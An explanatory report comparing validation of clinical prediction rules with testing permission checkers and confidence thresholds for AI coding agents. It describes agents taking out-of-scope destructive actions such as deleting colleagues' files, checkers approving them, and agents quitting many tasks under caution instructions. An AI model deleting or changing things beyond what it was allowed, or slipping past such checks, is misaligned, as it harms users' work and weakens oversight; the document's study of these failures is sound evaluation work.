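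But the same score meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the other three systems could set it at 29, 35 and 37. If Michigan had used the threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60%. Each hospital had adjusted the model before using it, which may explain part of the difference. Similarly, a threshold of 95% for an agent might be right at one company and too low at another, even if the agent ranks dangerous and safe deletions equally well at both.

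The study also shows that leaving cases out of a test can make a rule look better than it is. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour if the result of a common blood test is missing. At Michigan, 30% of the sepsis cases began in that hour without a result, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. If the model caught 60% of the other 70%, it caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases. An agent's rule likewise can't prevent harm from actions it is never applied to.

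### Auto mode on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, published in April 2026 by researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich, is an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode. It used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for four kinds of task: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how direct they were, how many things they might cover and whether a mistake would affect a live system. One might name the exact job to cancel, while another might refer only to "the stale jobs" within a range of ticket numbers.

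For each request, an answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change. The agent was not allowed to change jobs, files or branches that belonged to someone else, or to the wrong ticket or environment. The researchers ran the agent in isolated copies of these systems, where it attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| | Out of scope | Authorised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the action | 27 | 22 | 49 |
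| Auto mode allowed the action | 115 | 89 | 204 |
| Total | 142 | 111 | 253 |

The miss rate was 81.0% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%), compared with the 17% Anthropic had reported, and the false-block rate was 19.8%, compared with 0.4%. Some of the actions never reached the permission checker, but the checker approved most of the out-of-scope actions that did.

The 81% miss rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Deleting stored files accounted for 84 of the 142 out-of-scope actions, and auto mode missed 78 of those. It missed 37 of 58, or 64%, for the other three tasks together, and 17 of 22 for branches alone.

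Anthropic's figures and the new ones can both be right, because they describe different cases. Anthropic's 52 overreaching actions came from its employees' everyday work, and somebody had noticed each of them. The 128 ambiguous requests put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and their names differed by only a few characters. The researchers call their test a stress test and say it does not contradict Anthropic's results.

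A developer who wants to know the miss rate in practice would need to know how often users make such ambiguous requests. Suppose that a share a of all dangerous actions resemble those in the stress test and the rest resemble Anthropic's. The overall miss rate is then

(1 − a) × 17% + a × 81%

which is 33% if a is a quarter and 49% if it is a half. False blocks work the same way. If 2% of acceptable actions came from ambiguous requests, the false-block rate would double, from 0.4% to about 0.8%. Neither study measured these shares.

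A language model, Claude Opus, compared each action with the answer key. A person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44, and reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. The person used the same answer key, so this check could not test whether the key was fair.

### Rules that nobody had stated

Yang, Zhou and colleagues examined the answer key more closely in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026). They gave the same 128 tasks to a newer version of Claude Code and to two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each with its own permission checker.

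| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These figures are not a ranking of the products, because each checker judged only what its own agent proposed. The samples are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Code's miss rate runs from roughly 35% to 72%. The checker's decisions also varied between runs. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, it missed 10 in the first rerun and 16 in the second.

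Even so, none of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones in these cases. Codex's checker blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the authorised ones.

Yang and colleagues then found that recognizing 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions required a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of the agent's earlier commands. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request does not include that limit. Looking up who owns each file would not reveal that the agent may not delete other people's files.

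The researchers next added the missing rules to each request, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which environment, and submitted the same recorded actions again. Misses and false blocks both became less frequent, which moving a threshold could not have achieved. The three checkers' miss rates fell from between 67% and 92% to between 8% and 26%, and their false-block rates fell from between 10% and 42% to 2% or 3%.

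This is a best case, because the added rules came from the answer key. Real users would forget some rules and misstate others, which the study did not test. Some errors also remained. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker that cannot see earlier output cannot tell whose job it is. In a separate comparison of nine models, stating the rules cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and also showing the models earlier output cut it to 2%. Showing them the output without the rules did not help.

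Codex's checker sometimes approved actions it had rated as poorly authorised. In one run with the rules stated, it gave that rating to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, yet approved 16 of them. In almost every case, its explanation mentioned that the effects were small or reversible.

The agents themselves also behaved better when they repeated the 128 tasks with the rules stated. None of the three products proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended exactly as the answer key required rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code improved less, from 21% to 49%, partly because it often left tasks unfinished for other reasons.

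### What the labels should measure

To measure how much damage gets past a rule, a developer should count every harmful action, including those the checker could not have recognised. If an agent deletes a colleague's file, the colleague has lost it even if nobody told the checker whose files to protect.

To decide what to fix, the developer also needs to know what information the checker had. If the request ruled out an action and the checker approved it, the checker needs improving. If nobody stated the rule, a better checker may not help, and the remedy is to write the rule down or have the agent ask. The 81% miss rate from April was measured with the same answer key, so unstated rules probably explain much of it too, although Yang and colleagues did not recheck those actions.

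The answer key may also be stricter than a real user would be. Someone who asks an agent to cancel "the stale jobs" may mean everybody's. Approving the cancellation of a colleague's dead job would then count as a miss in the test but harm no one. A developer can't settle this with invented users, but for real deletions they can ask the user and the branch's authors.

Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a miss rate also describe how they labelled the actions, what limits the requests stated, and what the checker could see. Without those details, readers cannot compare a miss rate of 17% with one of 81%.

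### The same operation with and without permission

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a further test, which avoids the problem of unstated rules by giving the checker the policy and the evidence it needs. The test has 50 scenarios, each with one operation in four situations, two that permit it and two that forbid it. A refund, for example, might be allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden once the manager has withdrawn it. A checker that always allows or always blocks will be wrong half the time. Three security specialists labelled the 200 situations independently, and all three agreed on 186.

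The researchers used 160 of the situations to test eight checkers. Only Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, which is made for applying written policies, made no mistakes. One of the other six, designed to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, probably because a refund doesn't look harmful in itself.

Jing and colleagues then tested three of the models on 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems. These systems use formal rules to determine who may do what, so the software supplied the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time. Safeguard, which had just scored 100%, blocked 174 of the 767 permitted requests, or 23%, and allowed 12 of the 448 forbidden ones, or 2.7%.

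The 2.7% miss rate is consistent with the first test. By the calculation used earlier for perfect scores, catching all 80 forbidden operations is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3.7%. The 23% false-block rate is well above what the first test suggested. Safeguard had allowed all 80 permitted operations, and even if the 40 scenarios behind them count as only 40 independent cases, that result suggests a false-block rate of at most about 7%. The new requests were harder for Safeguard in a way that the first test could not have revealed. For instance, it failed to follow permissions that passed through several roles, so it denied an employee access to an expense claim she had submitted herself.

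The study also found that a checker can appear safe because it is broken. The researchers prompted a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to give its decision and reasons in a structured format. In one run it stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of those were blocked because the software could not read the model's answer. Only 10 of the 80 permitted operations got through. When the researchers forced the output into the right format, the model still stopped all 80 forbidden operations and let 71 of the permitted ones through. The miss rate was zero in both versions, so a test that measured only that rate would not have detected the problem.

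Most tests of language models use public examples that may have been in the models' training data, in which case they were not new cases. Medical researchers know which patients they used to build a rule, but developers who use another company's model often cannot know what it was trained on.

### Why no rule is validated for good

Papers often describe a rule as "validated", but *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* notes that researchers use the word inconsistently and that readers can wrongly take it as approval for use in practice. Van Calster and colleagues go further and argue, for three reasons, that no prediction model is ever truly validated.

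First, patients differ from place to place, even when studies use the same entry criteria. One model for predicting death from COVID-19 was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, it overestimated the risk, but the results varied so much that deaths at a new hospital could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 189% of the number predicted. Patients who resemble one another are also harder for a rule to separate. In a study of 104 models for heart disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 on the original patients to 0.64 on new ones, and about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike. Similarly, the stress test of auto mode was hard because the permitted and forbidden targets were so alike.

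The second reason is that people and machines measure things differently. One model appeared to detect hip fractures from X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients who were similar in age, symptoms and other respects, and who were X-rayed on the same type of scanner with the same priority, the AUROC fell to 0.52. The model had apparently relied on signs of how the hospital handled each patient. A permission checker tuned on one company's records could learn that branches with a certain prefix are safe to delete, which might be true only at that company.

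Third, patients, treatments and measurements change over time. Using a model can also make its predictions less accurate, because fewer of the patients it flags will fall ill if doctors treat them successfully. For agents, the model, the software around it and the users' habits may all change within months.

A well-run test is still useful because it can show how a rule performed on a given set of cases, with a given reference standard, at a given time. If it includes enough cases, it can also show that the rule's probabilities were accurate in that setting. Good results from dozens of varied settings would be much stronger evidence, especially if they were similar, but the rule could still perform poorly in the next setting. Van Calster and colleagues therefore want researchers to build fewer new models and test the promising ones more widely.

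### Testing across teams and before local use

A developer with records from several organisations can start measuring this variation while deriving the rule. With five companies, for example, the developer derives a threshold from four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each company has been left out once. If the miss rate is 8% to 12% at every company, the developer has some reason to expect a similar rate at a sixth. If it is 5% at four companies and 40% at the other, the average of 12% is a poor guide to any of them, and the developer should find out why that one company is different.

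Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local test before relying on a model in a new place. For an agent, the safest way is to run the rule silently. The software records what the rule would have decided about each deletion, while users continue to approve deletions as before. The four health systems did something similar when they switched to Epic's second sepsis model. They kept the first one running in the background, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two on the same patients.

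Such a test can measure false blocks quickly. If the false-block rate has risen from 0.4% to 20%, the rule would stop about ten of 50 acceptable deletions. Measuring misses takes far longer, because dangerous actions are rarer and a common rule of thumb is to use at least 100 to 200 cases from the rarer group. A small team may never record that many. It could combine its records with those of similar teams, or run the rule on invented dangerous requests that match its own projects and its users' phrasing. A low false-block rate doesn't show that the rule is working. At Montefiore, the syncope rule raised no more false alarms than before but missed a quarter of the serious cases.

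## Measuring whether the rule improves results

A rule that passes external validation may still make no difference in practice. People may ignore it, they may already do as well without it, or it may change their behaviour in ways that cancel the benefit. An impact study checks for these problems by comparing results with and without the rule in use.

### Why an accurate rule may not help

*Grasping the big picture* (Moes, Dafsari and colleagues, 2024) describes short screening tools that help neurologists find patients with Parkinson's disease who might benefit from treatments such as deep brain stimulation. Up to half of the patients whose doctors think such a treatment appropriate refuse or postpone it, so even a perfect tool would leave many of them untreated.

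A rule also helps little where people already decide well. *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (Morgenstern, 2023), a critique by an emergency physician, cites two studies of PECARN, a rule for deciding which children with a head injury need a scan. Where doctors scanned 21% of these children, the rule reduced the rate to 15%. In an Italian study, where doctors scanned only 7.3%, the rate afterwards was 8.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

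The third problem, which may matter most for agents, is that a user who trusts a permission checker may give the agent larger tasks, stop watching it and become careless about backups. A study that measured only harm per action could therefore show an improvement even though total harm rose. For example, if the checker halves the harm per action but the agent takes three times as many actions, total harm rises by half.

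### The Canadian C-spine and CT head trials

The Canadian C-spine rule tells doctors which patients with a possible neck injury need an X-ray or a scan. In its validation study, it caught 161 of 162 important injuries. In *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation*, Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues (2007) still wanted a trial because a broken neck is much more serious than a broken ankle, so doctors might not trust the rule enough to follow it. Even during the validation study, doctors skipped one of the rule's steps, checking how far the patient could turn their neck, in 10% of patients.

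*Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues) reports the trial, which covered 11,824 patients at 12 emergency departments. The researchers paired hospitals with similar imaging rates and randomly chose one of each pair to adopt the rule. This is a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole groups to use the rule or not. Assigning individual patients would not have worked well, because once doctors had learned the rule, it could still influence how they treated patients assigned to go without it.

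Doctors at the six chosen hospitals were given pocket cards, posters and an hour of teaching. They also had to fill in a form before any neck imaging, either ticking the rule's criteria or giving a reason for overriding it. The other six hospitals carried on as before.

Stiell, Clement and Grimshaw (2010), in *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule*, tried the same approach and trial design with a rule for head scans. The trial had 4,531 patients and ran at about the same time in the same emergency departments.

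| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Neck imaging, hospitals given the rule | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| Neck imaging, other hospitals | 52.8% | 58.9% |
| Head scans, hospitals given the rule | 62.8% | 76.2% |
| Head scans, other hospitals | 67.5% | 74.1% |

The C-spine rule reduced imaging but the CT head rule did not, even though both identified every important injury in the patients whose forms could be checked (23 neck injuries and 88 brain injuries). Nobody could have predicted this difference from the rules' sensitivity. Neither trial found a patient whom doctors had sent home with a missed injury.

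In the C-spine study, the hospitals given the rule started with a higher imaging rate, so some of the convergence could have happened by chance. But the researchers then removed the forms and other measures and kept collecting data for another year without telling the hospitals. Imaging stayed at 53.1% where doctors had learned the rule and rose to 61.7% elsewhere. Chance convergence would not have opened a gap in the opposite direction.

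One likely reason the CT head rule failed is that doctors were already scanning 62.8% of patients, and the validation study had suggested that they would still scan about 62.4% if they followed the rule. Doctors also overrode it more often than the C-spine rule. They ordered a scan against its advice 141 times, compared with 40 times in the C-spine trial, which had nearly twice as many completed forms. Some told the researchers that in a crowded department it was quicker to scan a patient and send them home than to examine them thoroughly. Many felt that they could get round the form without consequences.

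Scans rose by about twice as much at the hospitals that adopted the CT head rule, and Morgenstern thinks the rule may have done harm. The trial is too small to show this, because with six pairs of hospitals a difference of that size could easily be chance. At one hospital given the rule, the scan rate rose to 94% as patient numbers almost doubled. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies* describes a second randomised trial, which combined reminders about the rule with feedback to doctors. Scans fell from 41.5% to 39.8% with the rule and from 42.9% to 42.7% without it, so again there was no clear benefit, and there was no sign of harm.

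A developer can check for the first of these problems with little effort. Before adding a threshold rule, they can measure how often users already stop dangerous deletions and how often they interrupt harmless ones. If the rule would do no better on either measure, the developer doesn't need to run a trial.

### PERC against usual care

The trial of PERC, the checklist for clots in the lungs, was designed to show that doctors could do fewer tests without missing more clots. *Effect of the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria on Subsequent Thromboembolic Events* (2018) reports the results for 1,916 patients in 14 French emergency departments, all of whom doctors already thought unlikely to have a clot. Each department used PERC for one period and worked as usual for another, in random order. In the PERC period, patients with none of the features on the checklist had no further tests for a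 clot.

Doctors scanned the lung arteries of 13% of patients in the PERC group and 23% in the other group. Patients in the PERC group also spent 36 minutes less in the department. Over the next three months, doctors found that they had missed a clot in one patient in the PERC group and none in the other group. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of at most 1.5 percentage points in the rate of missed clots. The upper confidence limit for the difference was 0.8 points, so PERC met this criterion.

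Doctors found clots in 14 patients at the first visit when they used PERC and in 26 when they did not. If the rule had caused them to miss a dozen dangerous clots, more than one patient would probably have come back ill. The difference may be due to chance, or ordinary testing may find some clots that would never have caused trouble. Researchers can distinguish harmless misses from harmful ones only by following patients afterwards.

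Having each group work both with and without the rule suits software well, because a permission checker can be switched off completely, whereas a doctor who has used PERC for months will still remember it during the period without it. The habits of the checker's users may take longer to change back.

### Rules against doctors' judgement

These trials compared a rule with what doctors already did, but most studies of medical rules don't. JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment* (2017) summarises a survey by Schriger, Elder and Cooper of 18 years of research in a leading emergency medicine journal. Of 131 studies that could have compared a decision aid with doctors' unaided judgement, only 15 did. The researchers found six more comparisons published elsewhere. The decision aid did better than the doctors in two of the 21 comparisons.

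Morgenstern argues that this is unsurprising. Researchers often start a rule by asking experienced doctors what they look for, then keep only the few signs that predict best, so the finished rule uses less information than the doctors did. He concludes that medicine would be better off with no rules than with rules used as doctors use them now, though he would keep those that trials have shown to be beneficial. He lists six such rules, including PERC and the C-spine rule, and about 30 common rules that no controlled trial has shown to be beneficial.

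Some of these comparisons really compare two thresholds. In one study that Morgenstern cites, the C-spine rule caught 100% of neck injuries with a specificity of 44%, while doctors caught 92% with a specificity of 54%. But the researchers counted a doctor as clearing a patient whenever the doctor put the chance of injury below 5%. With a threshold of 1%, the doctors would have caught more injuries and ordered more scans, and might have matched the rule.

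The usual reply is that rules make care more consistent. Morgenstern accepts that a rule might help him at four in the morning or at the end of a 12-hour shift, even if it adds nothing when he is fresh. He also thinks rules could help weaker doctors, but points out that if they do so without improving average results, they must be making the best doctors worse. *When do clinical decision rules improve patient care* similarly suggests that one rule for abdominal injuries might reduce scans by up to 11% where committed doctors apply it consistently, but increase them elsewhere.

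So a rule is most likely to help when the person using it is tired, inexperienced or hurried. The doctors in these comparisons were trained experts thinking about one patient, whereas someone approving an agent's commands may have already clicked through dozens that day.

### People and auto mode on the same commands

Anthropic published a comparison of this kind in August 2026. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

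| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. With so many testers, chance cannot explain a gap of this size.

The table also shows that these reviewers would add little to auto mode. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, testers stopped six, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and users would have to answer every request again. A developer who wants a second check would do better with one that catches the dangerous commands auto mode misses.

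Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but careless testers may also have received a larger share of the later commands, because people who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the commands at random, or whether the same testers got worse as a session went on.

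Ordinary users similarly approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. Many of the rejected plans are probably harmless and just not what the user wanted. Still, people seem to pay more attention to one question about a whole task than to 50 about its parts. A fallback that asks once about all the branches an agent proposes to delete may therefore work better than one that asks about each.

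The study is limited because its testers had no work of their own at stake, and someone about to lose a month of their own code might read more carefully. The testers also lacked the project knowledge that helps an owner notice that a branch matters.

Each tester saw one obviously dangerous command. Its obviousness makes the testers' 13.6% more worrying, but it also makes auto mode look better than it should, since auto mode did far worse on the ambiguous requests in the independent stress test. Because the command was inserted from outside, it may also have had little to do with the task, which would help a checker that compares each action with the user's request to spot it.

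The comparison also left out false blocks, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's low false-block rate on ordinary actions was measured on a different set of cases, so the study does not show how many false blocks came with stopping the extra 794 commands.

Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want users to accept fewer interruptions. An outside company recorded the testers' answers, which helps, but Anthropic published the results in a product announcement. An independent group should repeat the study using its own commands. Even if auto mode stopped only half as many dangerous commands as reported, it would still stop about three times as many as these testers did.

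### Harm in real sessions

The tester study measured who would stop a command, but not whether anyone lost less work. To study that, Anthropic looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. It had a language model grade each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

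Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions get flagged as well as on how much harm occurs. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, that ten in each group contained serious harm, and that the safety systems flagged all ten. If they flagged 159 manual sessions in total and 417 in auto mode, the shares would be

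10 / 159 ≈ 6.3% and 10 / 417 ≈ 2.4%

although both groups had exactly the same amount of harm. Auto mode sessions might well attract more flags, because they tend to run longer. The bias could also run the other way, in which case auto mode would be better than it looks. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing the number of serious harms per 10,000 sessions, flagged or not, along with a check on a random sample of unflagged ones.

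That would leave the problem that users chose their own mode. In May and June, people had to turn auto mode on, and those who did may have been more experienced, kept better backups or worked on less delicate systems. The same problem affects Anthropic's figure that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more code changes. People who want to get a lot done may be the first to turn on a time-saving feature.

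Users on "manual approval" also don't always review each request. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. The 6.3% figure is therefore weak evidence about users who check each request carefully, who have the most to lose by switching.

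Auto mode is probably safer than the way a typical user approves requests, because both studies support this conclusion and they have different weaknesses. They provide much weaker evidence of how much damage auto mode prevents.

### Agents that may quit

Developers can also let the agent decide, by telling it in words when to stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this on 12 models in 144 tasks. A language model simulated the bank accounts, door locks, medical records and similar systems involved in the tasks. The users' requests were innocent but left out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to grant delivery access to Alice Smith, and the agent cannot tell which person the user means.

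Each model tried the tasks under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting. The second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out bad consequences or needed more information to act safely. A researcher who had not seen the tasks wrote the third set, so nobody could have tailored it to them.

Another model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Giving agents permission to quit raised safety by 0.17 points on average. Telling them they must quit when unsure raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

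| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The average helpfulness loss of 0.03 is misleading because it combines a loss of about 0.10 points among the six proprietary models with a gain of about 0.04 among the open-weight models. Several of those gains came from models that hardly ever quit, so those gains are probably noise. Among the models that responded to the instruction, GPT-4o lost a substantial amount of helpfulness.

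Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72% of its tasks and remained almost as helpful, probably because it had not been very helpful to begin with. Every task contained a trap, so an agent that continued often did the wrong thing. Ordinary work contains few traps, and an agent that quit that many ordinary tasks would be useless. The study had no ordinary tasks, so it could not measure how often the instruction makes agents quit without reason. It also ended each task when the agent quit, so it did not count the time a user would spend answering a question or finishing the job.

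The study measured both safety and helpfulness on the same tasks, unlike Anthropic's tester study. Its results are good evidence that a clear instruction can make some models more cautious in risky situations. The models tested are older, though, and the newest, GPT-5, started out much safer, so it had less room to improve.

### A threshold or the agent's own judgement

The quitting instruction contains no number, so the agent has to judge what counts as unsure. Some developers are moving in this direction. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* keeps firm boundaries but relies more on the model's judgement in cases the instructions don't cover.

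Morgenstern's objection applies here too. If an agent can already weigh everything it knows about a branch, a rule that only compares one number with a cut-off may discard some of that information. PERC has the same fault, since it treats a patient who fails only because they are 51 the same as one with several signs of a clot. A capable agent might see that a branch is nearly worthless and delete it at 93% confidence, or notice something strange and ask before deleting it at 97%.

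The evidence for the threshold so far is limited to exam questions, on which models usually scored better when software applied the cut-off than when they decided for themselves. This may change as models improve, and answering exam questions is very different from taking actions such as deleting files.

A developer can also combine a threshold with the agent's judgement. The agent can use its full judgement about a case to form the confidence figure, while the threshold sets only how high that figure must be for the agent to act without asking. If the rule is one-way, the agent can still ask when its confidence is above the threshold, as doctors did when they X-rayed badly swollen ankles.

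### A trial that could settle the question

A randomised trial of the branch rule should assign whole teams rather than individuals, for the same reason that the Canadian trials assigned hospitals. Colleagues share branches, settings and habits, and one person's agent can delete another's work. If only half of a team had the rule, the other half would benefit too, and the trial would underestimate the rule's effect.

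The study should compare the rule with what each team already does, even if its members have turned off some checks. Careful approval of every command would be a poor comparison because few people do it. A third group of teams could use the same agent with no threshold, only an instruction to ask when it is unsure. That would test the rule against the agent's own judgement, a kind of comparison that Schriger and colleagues found missing from most medical studies.

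The main outcome should be the total time each team loses per week, including time spent redoing destroyed work, answering the agent's questions and doing by hand what the rule blocked. Measuring by team and week, instead of by action, would show whether the rule had led people to give agents more dangerous work. The researchers should also record how much work each team completes, since a team that gets twice as much done may reasonably accept a little more damage.

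The researchers should count serious losses separately, because an average could hide a few of them. Three months after each deletion, someone would ask the people who had worked on the branch whether they had missed it. Whoever judges the answers should not know which group the team was in. The researchers should search for harm equally hard in every group, and also check a random sample of sessions that nobody complained about.

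Serious harm is rare, so the trial must be large. Suppose that it occurs in one session in 1,000 at present, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rule that halves this rate. The standard formula for the number of sessions in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0005, this gives about 47,000 sessions per group. That figure assumes sessions are independent, but sessions from the same team resemble each other. To correct for this, researchers multiply by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per team and ρ measures how alike a team's sessions are. If each team contributes 200 sessions and ρ is 0.01, the multiplier is about 3, so each group needs about 140,000 sessions, or about 700 teams.

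The Canadian trials needed only 12 hospitals because more than half of their patients had imaging, so even a modest change was detectable. Few developers could recruit 1,400 teams. A smaller trial could still measure lost time and interruptions, and could insert simulated dangerous commands into the sessions of consenting teams. That test would repeat Anthropic's tester study on people's own projects, though it would again measure stopped commands rather than lost work.

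A large AI company could run the full trial while releasing a new feature. A stepped-wedge trial suits a company that intends to give everyone the feature anyway, because every group starts without the rule and the groups adopt it one after another, in random order, until all have it. *Pragmatic Strategy Empowering Paramedics to Assess Low-Risk Trauma Patients* (Vaillancourt, Charette and colleagues, 2020) uses this design to study paramedics who apply the C-spine rule to decide which patients can travel without having their necks immobilised.

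Anthropic's staggered release of auto mode came close to a randomized experiment. New sessions on its individual and team plans started using auto mode by default on 14 August 2026, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in, with a change planned for the following month. Enterprise customers differ too much from the others for a fair comparison. If Anthropic had randomly chosen which teams switched first, it could have compared the harm in the two groups before the second group switched.

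## When a rule must be tested again

A trial of the branch rule might take a year, and by then the agent, its permission checker and the teams using them will probably have changed. These changes can make a threshold wrong even if every earlier test was sound. The right fix depends on whether the base rate has changed, the confidence figure now means something different, or the agent can do new things.

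### What each kind of change does to the error rates

Take again the rule that stops 90% of dangerous branch deletions and 20% of acceptable ones, and suppose that one of three things happens.

- The base rate doubles from 5% to 10%, because new staff leave more unfinished work in old branches.
- A new version of the agent reports higher confidence in everything, so fewer deletions of either kind fall below the threshold.
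- The agent gains a tool for deleting cloud storage, and proposes 200 such deletions on top of the usual 1,000. Of these, 20 are dangerous. The rule stops only 8 of the 20, along with 9 of the 180 acceptable ones.

| | Original | Higher base rate | Higher confidence | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped | 45 of 50 | 90 of 100 | 35 of 50 | 53 of 70 |
| Acceptable actions stopped | 190 of 950 | 180 of 900 | 76 of 950 | 199 of 1,130 |
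| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 70% | 76% |
| False-block rate | 20% | 20% | 8% | 18% |
| Permitted actions that are dangerous | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Blocks that are justified | 19% | 33% | 32% | 21% |

When only the base rate changes, the error rates stay the same, but permitted deletions become twice as likely to be dangerous. In practice, the error rates often change too, as the ankle rule's did where fractures were more common.

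An increase in confidence is harder to notice because the rule seems to have improved. It interrupts users less than half as often, and a larger share of its blocks are justified, but it now misses 15 dangerous deletions instead of 5.

With the new tool, the rule works on branches as before. Its overall sensitivity is 76%, but its sensitivity for cloud storage is only 40%. The threshold may also be wrong for storage, even if the agent's confidence is accurate, because the developer calculated it from the loss of a branch.

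### Repairs in order of effort

When a medical rule does badly on new patients, Cowley and colleagues recommend updating it, and they describe several ways to do so. They advise against the tempting alternative of discarding the rule and deriving another from the new data, because the new data set is often much smaller and the old one still holds useful information.

The simplest is to shift the intercept. Many medical models calculate the log-odds of disease by adding weighted predictors to a constant, the intercept. If the disease has become more common, changing that constant can be enough to restore calibration. For the branch rule, the equivalent is to multiply the agent's odds of danger by the ratio of the new base odds to the old:

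(100 / 900) / (50 / 950) ≈ 2.11

An agent that is 95% confident that a deletion is safe puts the odds of danger at 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 2.11 gives 1 to 9, so a report of 95% now means a 90% chance that the deletion is safe. To keep the standard at a 95% chance of safety, the developer should raise the threshold to about 97.6%. This assumes that the agent was well calibrated before the change.

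The observed-to-expected ratio, one of the measures Van Calster and colleagues review, is a quick way to see whether a shift is needed. It is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. If the agent's confidence figures imply 50 dangerous deletions and reviewers find 100, the ratio is 2.

The next repair is rescaling, which is for a model whose predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough. Researchers adjust all the weights together. For a single confidence figure, this means multiplying its log-odds by a constant, as in temperature scaling. If the constant is one half, a reported confidence of 99% becomes 91%, 95% becomes 81%, and 50% stays the same. Meeting a real standard of 95% would then require a reported confidence of 99.7%.

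Both repairs leave the agent's ranking of its deletions unchanged, so for a rule that uses one confidence figure, they amount to moving the threshold. If the more confident agent in the table still ranked deletions as the old version did, a higher threshold would restore the original error rates.

If the ranking itself has got worse, the developer has to refit the rule, either by re-estimating the weight of each predictor or by adding a predictor, such as whether the branch is merged. This takes more labelled cases because there are more numbers to estimate. Deriving a new rule is the last resort, though it may be the only sensible choice for a tool like cloud storage, where the old predictors don't apply.

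### Recurring local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should test a model before using it and keep repeating the test. They say hospitals should stop treating one successful external validation as proof that a model is safe.

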